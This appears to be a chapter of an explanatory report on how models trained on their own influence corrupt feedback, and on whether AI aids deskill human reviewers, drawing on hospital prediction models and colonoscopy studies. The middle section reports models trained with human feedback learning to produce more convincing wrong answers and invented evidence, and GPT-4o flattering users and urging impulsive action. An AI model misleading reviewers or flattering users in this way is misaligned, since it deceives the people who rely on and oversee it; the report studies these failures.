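Contamination can occur even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a guest will cancel, so an agent phones, solves the problem and saves the booking. The record now shows a guest with all the warning signs who didn't cancel. A new model trained on many such records will predict that guests like this won't cancel, so agents will stop phoning them.

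Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, showed that repeated updates of this kind can settle at a prediction that accounts for its own effect, or swing back and forth between two values. They compare the problem to flu vaccination. A high risk of flu leads to widespread vaccination, which lowers the risk, and someone who looks only at the new figures might conclude that vaccination is unnecessary.

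An invented example shows both patterns. Suppose a group of patients has a 60% risk of an emergency admission if doctors do nothing, and doctors do more for patients with higher predicted risks:

actual risk = 60% − 0.5 × predicted risk

The first model correctly predicts that 60% of patients will need admission if doctors don't act on the prediction. Doctors do act, and only 30% need admission. The second model is trained on these results and predicts 30%, so doctors do less and 45% need admission. Later predictions are 45%, 37.5% and so on, until they settle at 40%. The model is then accurate, but 40% of patients need admission, compared with 30% when doctors acted on the first model's prediction, which looked wrong afterwards.

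If doctors respond twice as strongly, so that the 0.5 becomes 1, the predictions never settle. The first model predicts 60%, doctors prevent every admission, and the second model predicts 0%. Doctors then do nothing, the risk returns to 60%, and the cycle repeats. Liley and colleagues prove that predictions settle only if the actual risk doesn't change too sharply in response to them. They assume that the effects of an intervention wear off before the next update, which won't always be true.

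Estimates of the damage vary widely. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated a model that predicts deaths after admission to intensive care. They assumed that acting on its correct warnings prevented 5% of the deaths it predicted. After one retraining, the chance that the model rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived fell from 82% to 74%. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged fell from 44% to 27%.

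Prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly classified as safe would die because staff neglected them. Far more patients survive than die, so even 1% of survivors could add many misleading labels.

*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, by Colacci, Adam and colleagues, examines CHARTwatch, a system that has been used since October 2020 to predict which patients will deteriorate on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed records for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a deterioration. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act on those they agreed with. The researchers then evaluated retraining under a range of assumptions. The one closest to the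 hospital's experience was that alerts prevented about 10% of deteriorations.

Each retraining reduced the model's ranking accuracy by less than 2%, but the losses added up. The effect was far smaller than in Vaid and colleagues' simulation, even though the assumed rate of prevention was higher. The result comes from a research poster about one hospital, so it may not apply elsewhere, but it suggests that teams should estimate how often staff act on their own model's predictions before assuming that retraining will ruin it.

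The same effect complicates the decision to retrain. In a simulation described in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a model's measured performance dropped significantly as staff acted on more of its warnings and prevented more harm, although the model was as good as before. A hospital that saw only the falling score might retrain or abandon a useful tool. A hospital could also make the opposite mistake and keep a harmful model because its score stays high. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* explains that a model can stay accurate after release and still harm patients. In the palliative-care example, the deaths the model causes count as correct predictions.

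This problem has arisen in Scotland, where the national health service has used the same version of a score that predicts who will need emergency admission since 2012–13. Family doctors can look up their patients' scores. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024), in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, trained the next version on records of 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on the old score. Some patients may therefore look less at risk than they would be without the care that the old score prompted. The researchers found that a version trained on data up to 2014 worked equally well through 2017. The plan is to calculate new scores every month without retraining the model, which at least avoids adding to the problem each time the scores are updated.

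### When the model learns what reviewers approve

Reviewers who judge every output honestly can also contaminate feedback, because training on their approval makes approved outputs more common, including those with errors the reviewers missed. Suppose half of a model's errors are obvious and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other half are persuasive and reviewers catch 30%. The overall catch rate is 60%. If training removes most of the obvious errors, so that 90% of the remaining ones are persuasive, the catch rate falls to 36%, even though the reviewers are as skilled as before.

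Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward-based training described earlier. In one task, models answered questions about long passages and argued for their answers. In the other, they wrote short programs. Thirty-five people with experience of careful reading had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

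The training barely made the outputs more correct, but people approved more of them. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that people caught, for questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after the training:

| Task | What the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
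| Questions | Predicted preferences between chatbot replies | 9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

In the first row, people misjudged 58.5% of all the trained model's answers, which is worse than guessing at random between the two choices. They did make an effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

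The trained models made errors that were harder to catch with people's usual ways of checking. Their arguments were less often self-contradictory, and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read, so people relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed them all. Before training, faulty programs typically failed the first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the problem came from what the training rewarded, not from reinforcement learning itself. The programming result is a less direct test of human feedback, because the reward came from two simple tests rather than people's verdicts. Wen and colleagues chose these tests because most people checked programs in a similar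 way. The models were also small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters, and the reviewers worked under tight time limits. Stronger models might make fewer errors, but their remaining errors could be harder to spot.

OpenAI had a related public failure in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer more agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the added reward, along with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept such behaviour in check. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that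 it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The update looked good in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the release on April 25 and began to withdraw the update three days later.

The trial with users was weak evidence because it counted the same thumbs ratings that the training had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. The expert testers used a different standard and came closest to noticing the problem. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and block an update over concerns about the model's behaviour, even when user trials look good. OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the ratings,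 because the update also added newer data and changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations.

### Getting cleaner labels

The easiest precaution is to record what each reviewer saw: the model's version, its draft or score, any highlighted passages, and whether the reviewer answered before seeing the model's output. Without this record, a team can't later separate labels the model may have influenced from independent ones. Vaid and colleagues warn that hospitals could end up permanently storing the two mixed together.

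The record also allows a check that Adam and colleagues proposed in 2020. Before reviewers can see the model's decisions, the team takes the posts they call harmful and measures what share the model also marked as harmful. If this share jumps when reviewers start to see the same model's decisions, they are probably following the model. But a record can't show what a reviewer would have decided alone. When Vaid and colleagues gave the retrained model information about which patients' predictions staff had acted on, or removed those patients from the data, the model still flagged too many patients who survived.

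Excluding affected cases can work better, depending on which ones the team removes. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation, discarding every new case that the model had marked as positive worked almost as well as discarding only the incorrect labels. But the only new positive examples left are ones the model missed, so it gets no recent examples of the problems it already detects.

Colacci and colleagues removed only the patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate, and report that this may reduce the damage. It could also introduce a new bias. If 40 of 100 patients with alerts deteriorate and the team removes the other 60, all the remaining patients with alerts are ones who deteriorated. The model could then learn that patients with alerts face a risk close to 100%, so the team would need other data to calibrate it.

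Leaving some cases untouched by the model avoids this. Liley and colleagues suggest calculating no score for a randomly chosen group, so that their outcomes show what happens without the model. However, these people lose any benefit from it. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients a year, 500 of whom would deteriorate without alerts, and alerts prevent one in ten of these cases. If the hospital leaves out 5% of patients, about 25 of them will deteriorate, including two or three whom an alert would have helped. Those 25 cases are also very few to train a model on. The tradeoff is much better for refund messages, where the only drawback is the time agents spend writing some replies from scratch.

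Having reviewers judge a sample of cases before seeing the model's output, as described earlier, also produces labels that the model hasn't influenced. Adam and colleagues recommend recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction, because the difference shows how much the model influenced them. If an independent judgement takes three minutes and an ordinary review takes one, collecting independent judgements for 10% of cases adds 20% to reviewers' time. Under Taori and Hashimoto's formula, those independent labels would limit the drift to ten times what one round of training adds, even if reviewers copied the model on every other case.

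Independent judgements also help against persuasive errors, because an agent who has already worked out a $200 refund has a figure to compare with the draft. On long or difficult work, a reviewer may not be able to reach the right answer alone in a few minutes. Wen and colleagues note that verdicts from experts working without time limits cost too much for large-scale training, so a team might save them for release tests and a small part of the training data. Labels made without the model are only as accurate as the people who make them, so if agents can no longer work out refunds themselves, many of their answers will be wrong even when the draft is hidden.

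## Whether working with a model makes reviewers worse at catching errors

No published study seems to have followed reviewers of AI outputs for months and tested whether they become worse at catching errors by themselves. The closest evidence comes from doctors who use AI to look for growths in the bowel. In Poland, doctors who had begun using AI on some days found fewer growths on the days without it. In Norway, doctors who used AI for a while and then stopped did about as well as before, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

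### What would count as proof

Deskilling is a lasting loss of skill, so a study has to measure what people can do without the model, both before and after they have worked with it. It also needs a comparison group who do the same job over the same period without the model. Suppose 20 support agents start using a model's drafts in January and 20 colleagues carry on without them. In January and again in July, both groups look for errors in fresh drafts with no help:

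| | Catch rate in January | Catch rate in July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who used the model | 70% | 60% | −10 points |
| Agents who didn't | 70% | 66% | −4 points |

Perhaps the refund policy became more complicated in March, making errors harder for everyone to spot. In that case, the model accounts for only 6 of the 10 points, and without the comparison group, researchers would have attributed all 10 to the model.

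Reviewers should be randomly assigned to work with or without the model, because otherwise the two groups may differ from the start. If the groups are large, random assignment can replace the January test, since both groups will have started at about the same level.

The researchers need to compare false-alarm rates too, in case the agents have only become more reluctant to object. A loss may also be temporary, so the researchers should test the agents again after a few weeks of work without the model. If their catch rate soon returns to 66%, they were out of practice or had got used to relying on the model.

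Such a study would need each group to judge about 1,900 faulty drafts in each test, or 96 per agent, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point difference in the example. Having fewer agents judge more drafts each is a poor substitute, because 1,900 verdicts from three agents mostly show how those three review rather than how agents in general do.

### Days without AI in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through a patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the live video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

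*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how often endoscopists found adenomas without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021. Because the centres were in a trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

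The doctors' catch rate can't be calculated from their detection rate, because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed. But if the share of patients with adenomas stayed the same, the doctors' chance of finding them fell by about a fifth (22.4 ÷ 28.4 = 0.79). The same proportional fall would take the reviewer in the earlier table from catching 70 of 100 faulty drafts to 55.

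But the share of patients with adenomas may have changed. Suppose 40% of the earlier patients had one and the doctors found it in 71% of those patients, which gives a detection rate of 28.4%. If only 31.5% of the later patients had one, equally skilled doctors would get 22.4%. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, soon after the AI arrived, and the centres used the free time to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382.

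The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex left the result almost unchanged. The researchers couldn't fully adjust for the reason patients needed a colonoscopy, which was unknown for more than a third of them.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, calls differences between the patients a major concern. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the time doctors spend looking as they draw the camera back out. Doctors who suddenly had far more patients may have looked more quickly, which would be bad for the patients but wouldn't mean the doctors had lost skill.

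The results on days with AI are hard to interpret too. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Either the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the decline, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors got worse, and that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse from using it. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before.

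*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* repeats another published objection, that neither the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced ones fell significantly. The objection is weak for adenomas in general, because their number fell about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43 per colonoscopy, which is nearly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The fall probably missed statistical significance because the number varies so much between patients. The objection is stronger for advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, because their number hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But they are so rare that the data can't rule out a fall of almost half.

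The loss was also uneven. The five women among the 19 endoscopists account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest before AI. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results are partly luck and later results tend to be more ordinary.

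Even if the doctors did get worse, they may not have lost a skill. Each did an average of only 39 colonoscopies with AI during the period studied, not counting their share of the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, which the researchers excluded. It would be surprising if so few erased an ability built up over more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A drop in effort or attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who over-rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around the picture less when AI was marking it.

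The doctors were still using AI on other days, so the study can't show whether they would have recovered if they had stopped using it. The study also had no comparison group. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a "signal", its label for findings from single studies or from designs that leave room for other explanations.

### After the AI is removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors get worse after they stop using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before using AI, while using it and after stopping. Seven of them were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more than 1,000.

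| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer | A polyp that looked 5 mm or larger | A polyp that looked 5 mm or larger |
| When they worked without AI | Between days with AI | After giving up AI | After giving up AI |
| Average number of colonoscopies with AI | 39 | 181 | 93 |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
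| Detection rate with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| 95% range for the later rate | 17.9% to 26.8% | 23.1% to 30.7% | 27.0% to 38.6% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first and last phases, but that doesn't mean that nothing was lost. For the experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues estimate that the odds of a find after giving up AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of the interval corresponds to this detection rate:

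odds before = 0.283 ÷ 0.717 = 0.395

odds after, at worst = 0.395 × 0.76 = 0.300

detection rate after, at worst = 0.300 ÷ 1.300 = 23.1%

The experienced doctors could therefore have lost about 5 points, nearly as much as the doctors in Poland. Their part of the study had about a 90% chance of detecting a 6-point fall but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 3-point fall. Detecting a 3-point fall reliably would take about 3,400 colonoscopies in each phase, more than three times as many as these doctors did. Combining the results for experienced and inexperienced doctors narrows the range, but the overall rate could still have fallen from 29.7% to about 26%.

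The difference between the two countries' results could also be due to chance. If AI had the same effect on experienced doctors in both, results at least this far apart would occur about 7% of the time.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss seen in Poland may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would fit both results, but nobody tested the Norwegian doctors without AI during the months they were using it, so they may never have had a loss to recover from. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and people have little reason to depend on an aid that doesn't help them. Some also found its alert sound disturbing. The result may therefore be weak evidence about reviewers who get real help from a model.

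The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian study counted only polyps that doctors judged by eye to be at least 5 mm across, and it didn't require a laboratory to confirm what they were. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that many of the extra growths found with AI are very small adenomas. If doctors who use AI stop looking as hard for tiny growths, the Polish measure would fall and the Norwegian one might not. The steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland fits this explanation, though neither study tested it.

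Differences between patients complicate the Norwegian results as well. Among the experienced doctors' patients, the share who came for a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer fell from 11.4% to 8.0%. These patients are about twice as likely to have a polyp as those who come with symptoms, so this change alone would lower the detection rate by almost a percentage point. The inexperienced doctors' later patients were older, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes probably raised the detection rate, which could hide a small loss.

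The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain in polyp detection, from 31.9% to 36.3%, mostly reflects a change in which of them did the colonoscopies. Three of the seven did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. The group found polyps in 173 of its last 476 colonoscopies, and would have found them in about 170 if every doctor had kept their original rate.

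These doctors did the last colonoscopies an average of 17 months after the first ones. The lack of change could mean that AI held them back, since people who are still learning might improve in that time. But Pedersen and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' detection rates stayed flat after the first 300 colonoscopies. The study had no group of trainees who never used AI, which would have settled the question.

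### Longer use and training with AI

Three months may be too short for a lasting loss to appear. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes a longer study, in which 53 endoscopists did 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% kept improving on colonoscopies without AI, and those with lower rates didn't change significantly.

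This is better evidence against a steady decline than the Norwegian study, because the doctors were still using AI and had years to get worse. However, Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors can improve for many other reasons over three years. Without a comparison group, nobody knows whether the doctors who improved would have improved more without AI, or whether the others would have improved too.

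People who learn with AI may do better later. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) followed six Polish doctors, three of whom trained with AI and three without. After at least 500 supervised colonoscopies, each doctor did 1,000 without AI. Those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile polyps, which lie flat and are easy to miss, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%.

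Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the doctors who had trained with AI learned from its frequent alerts to look more carefully. These doctors spent about a minute longer on each examination, although examination times were missing for 38% of patients.

The study compares only three trainees with three others, so its 6,000 patients make the difference look more reliable than it is. The inexperienced doctors in Norway had detection rates from 22% to 46% before they used AI. If the Polish trainees varied as much, two groups of three would differ by 5 percentage points or more about two times in five, even if AI had no effect. The result is a reason to test AI as a teaching tool, but it doesn't yet show that it works.

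Larger studies haven't settled the question because they measured how doctors perform while using AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and says the priority for research is how training with AI affects later work without it.

### Less practice and less effort

Randomised experiments outside medicine have found that people do worse without AI immediately after using it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three of them. Participants worked through a series of problems, and chance decided whether they had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which already had the answers. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone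 solved three more problems alone:

| Task | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first row is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test by copying its answers. As a result, the analysis left out 43 people who worked alone and only 6 who had the assistant. The second experiment tested everyone before the assistant appeared, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

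Some of the gap came from participants giving up and skipping problems. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for people who hadn't. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so participants had only their own motivation to keep trying.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. People who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. The people who asked for answers had also done 11 points better on the test before they had the assistant. But participants chose how to use it, so people less willing to make an effort may have asked for more answers.

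The experiments mainly show the effects of missed practice and reduced effort, since anyone is unlikely to have forgotten how to add fractions in ten minutes. The people without AI had just practised on about a dozen problems, while many of the others had practised on few or none. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. The result suggests that reviewers may give up on difficult cases too quickly in the first hours after an assistant fails.

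Missed practice matters most to people who are still learning. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half were also told to use an AI assistant. On a quiz about what they had learned, the engineers who used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code.

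That task is among the closest in this research to reviewing a model's outputs, but the people doing it failed to learn a skill rather than losing one they had. Greengrass warns that experienced people can have the same problem with unfamiliar cases. For example, an agent who learns a new refund policy only by approving drafts may never notice when a draft gets it wrong.

### Years of automation

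Evidence on longer periods comes mostly from older kinds of automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

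Recognising a failed instrument is much like noticing that a draft relies on the wrong policy. The study of pilots therefore suggests that reviewers may keep routine skills, such as writing a polite reply, while losing the ability to tell when something is wrong. But Casner and colleagues studied only 16 pilots, and they didn't test them before they began flying automated aircraft or compare them with pilots who never had. The result therefore doesn't show whether the pilots had lost skill, or how much.

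An accounting firm gives a clearer example of lost skills. Lenharo describes a 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had relied on automated software, though not AI, for more than a decade. When the firm stopped using it, the accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a later paper by the researchers on the same case, argues that both the staff and the company had become complacent and hadn't noticed the skills fading while the software worked.

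This case comes closest to what people usually mean by deskilling, because the accountants had done the work themselves, stopped for years and then couldn't do it. It can't show how common such losses are, since researchers are more likely to write about a firm that ran into trouble than about one that switched software without problems. It also applies most directly to tasks that a model takes over completely, since a reviewer who checks every refund still practises working out refunds.

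Lenharo cites a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of doctors were concerned about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. These figures don't measure how many have actually lost skills. If skills fade unnoticed, as they seem to have done at the accounting firm, the people who aren't worried could have lost the most.

### How far this applies to reviewers of AI outputs

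The colonoscopy studies come closest to reviewers' work because endoscopists also search for something that is usually absent and easy to miss. But an endoscopist with AI still examines the whole bowel, while a support agent with a draft no longer writes the reply. The agent gets less practice at working out refunds and more at reading finished text. The agent may keep both skills by calculating each refund before approving the draft, but approving drafts at a glance gives no practice at either.

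Endoscopists can also learn from a laboratory whether the growth they removed was an adenoma. An agent who approves a wrong refund may never hear about it, so they have fewer chances to notice their judgement getting worse. Reviewers could therefore lose more skill than endoscopists do, though nobody has compared the two groups.

The most direct evidence on reviewers suggests the opposite, because participants in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study became more accurate without help as they practised. But they were still new to the task, and the study had no comparison group that never used an assistant. It doesn't show what happens to someone who is already good at catching a model's errors and then relies on an assistant for a year.

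When a large organisation introduces a model, it could also test whether using it makes reviewers worse at catching errors. The US Veterans Health Administration equipped 42 randomly selected facilities with AI for colonoscopy, and researchers compared them with 97 others (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). The study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies and 816 endoscopists, and AI increased adenoma detection at every skill level. The study could also have measured deskilling if the doctors in both groups had done some colonoscopies without AI before it arrived and again a year later. A company could give the model to a randomly chosen half of its teams first, and test all its reviewers without the model before and after.

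## Measuring and maintaining reviewers' unaided skill

When reviewers use an aid (any tool that helps people spot errors, such as an assistant that flags suspicious refunds), their results at work include errors the aid found for them, so those results don't show what they could catch alone. To find that out, an organisation has to test them with the aid switched off. It also has to decide how much unaided skill to maintain, because practice takes time, and reviewers who practise on real drafts let through errors that the aid would have caught.

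### A test with and without the aid

Gan and Gan proposed a test procedure in September 2026. For a team that checks refund replies, it might go like this:

1. Name the error that reviewers must catch, such as a refund that breaks the current policy. Decide how quickly they must catch it and what they could still consult if the aid failed.
2. Collect fresh cases with adjudicated labels, some faulty and some sound. If real errors are too rare, plant some, as with known-answer items.
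3. Have the same reviewers judge some of the cases with the aid and others without it, and count false alarms as well as misses.
4. Score the aid's own output on the same cases.
5. Repeat the test with new cases at regular intervals, and record how much unaided checking and training people do in between.

Test cases should resemble the ones people would face if the aid failed. If the aid is most likely to fail on a new kind of booking, a test on familiar bookings will overstate how well people would cope. The team also has to decide what people may use in an unaided test. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, points out that tests with and without sources measure different abilities, even when neither allows AI. Refund agents should have the policy and the booking record, which they would still have if the aid failed, but not a general chatbot that could replace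 the aid.

The score is the sensitivity index d′ introduced earlier, z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

In Gan and Gan's example, reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound cases. Unaided, they catch 50% of errors, so their d′ is z(50%) − z(5%) = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. With the aid, they catch 91.1%, which raises their d′ to 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993. To catch 90% unaided at the same false-alarm rate, they would need a d′ of 2.926.

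Squaring d′ makes it possible to compare people and the aid on one scale, because the squared values of independent sources of evidence add up:

| Who checks | Caught, at 5% false alarms | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without training in the task | 12.6% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Reviewers alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| The aid alone | 80.4% | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Reviewers with the aid | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
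| Reviewers alone, if they met a 90% target | 90.0% | 2.926 | 8.56 |

The reviewers score 2.71 and untrained people score 0.25, so the reviewers' training and experience account for 2.46. Meeting the 90% target would take 8.31 from training and experience, about 3.4 times the current 2.46.

The same calculation can reveal possible automation bias. Suppose that real reviewers with this aid caught only 80% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. They would be doing no better than the aid alone, and worse than the 91.1% predicted in the table. This could happen because they notice the same things as the aid, because they defer to it and ignore what they notice themselves, or because the aid gives only a pass or fail, which discards some of its evidence. The size of the shortfall doesn't show which explanation is right.

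It is also important to test the aid repeatedly, because it can fail silently. If guests start making a kind of booking it handles badly, its d′ will fall while it keeps running as usual.

### How many cases a test needs

A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. For the reviewers in the example, the 95% interval therefore runs from about 1.16 to 2.13, which corresponds to catching 32% to 68% of errors. Using 400 sound cases instead of 100 reduces the standard error to 0.16. The extra cases help because at a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 sound cases produce only about five false alarms, too few to estimate that rate precisely.

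In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers who get no practice or training lose 15% of their task-specific skill in each period, which could be a month or a quarter. After one period, the reviewers in the example would catch about 45% of errors instead of 50%. By the same formula, a team would need roughly 7,000 faulty and 7,000 sound cases in each test to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss. Seventy reviewers could do this by judging 100 of each. After five periods, the catch rate would be down to about 31%, and 400 of each in total would be enough. A small team can therefore detect a large loss over a long interval, but a small change from one test to the next is weak evidence that skill has changed.

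To estimate how fast skill fades, a team can compare each reviewer's score with their previous one, allowing for practice and training in between. Random error in the earlier score makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan's remedy is to score two halves of each test separately and use one half to correct for the error in the other.

Trattner calls a drop like the one from 91.1% to 50.0% when the aid is switched off the "tool-removal cost". It doesn't measure lost skill, because it would be just as large if the reviewers were as good as they had ever been. To measure what using an aid does to people's skill, Trattner proposes testing them on new cases after a delay and comparing them with two other groups, one that practises the same task without AI and one that spends the time on something unrelated. Suppose that the people who used the aid later catch 60% of errors alone,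 those who practised without it catch 66%, and those who did neither catch 55%. In that case, using the aid taught people something, but less than ordinary practice would have.

Trattner reports that in a four-week study of fact-checking by Rani and colleagues, people's accuracy on new claims immediately after using an AI fell from week to week. The study had no comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

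### Why a better aid can leave weaker reviewers

In Gan and Gan's simulation, mentioned earlier, the organisation bears the full cost of every missed error and knows that skill fades, so it cuts practice only when that saves money overall. The table adds a middling aid and shows how catch rates recover after the aid has worked for a long time and then fails:

| Aid | Routine work kept for practice | Caught with the aid | Caught when it first fails | One period later | Ten periods later |
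|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 71.5% |

While an aid is working, a given amount of human skill adds less if the aid is better. Suppose training raises reviewers' task-specific skill from 2 to 3 on the d′-squared scale. This raises the catch rate from 68% to 76% with the weakest aid, but only from 99.6% to 99.7% with the strongest. If the aid has failed, the same training raises the catch rate from 44% to 56%, but the organisation expects failures to be uncommon and gives them little weight.

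These results are simulated and rest on assumed costs, but they do show that the outcome doesn't require careless or short-sighted management.

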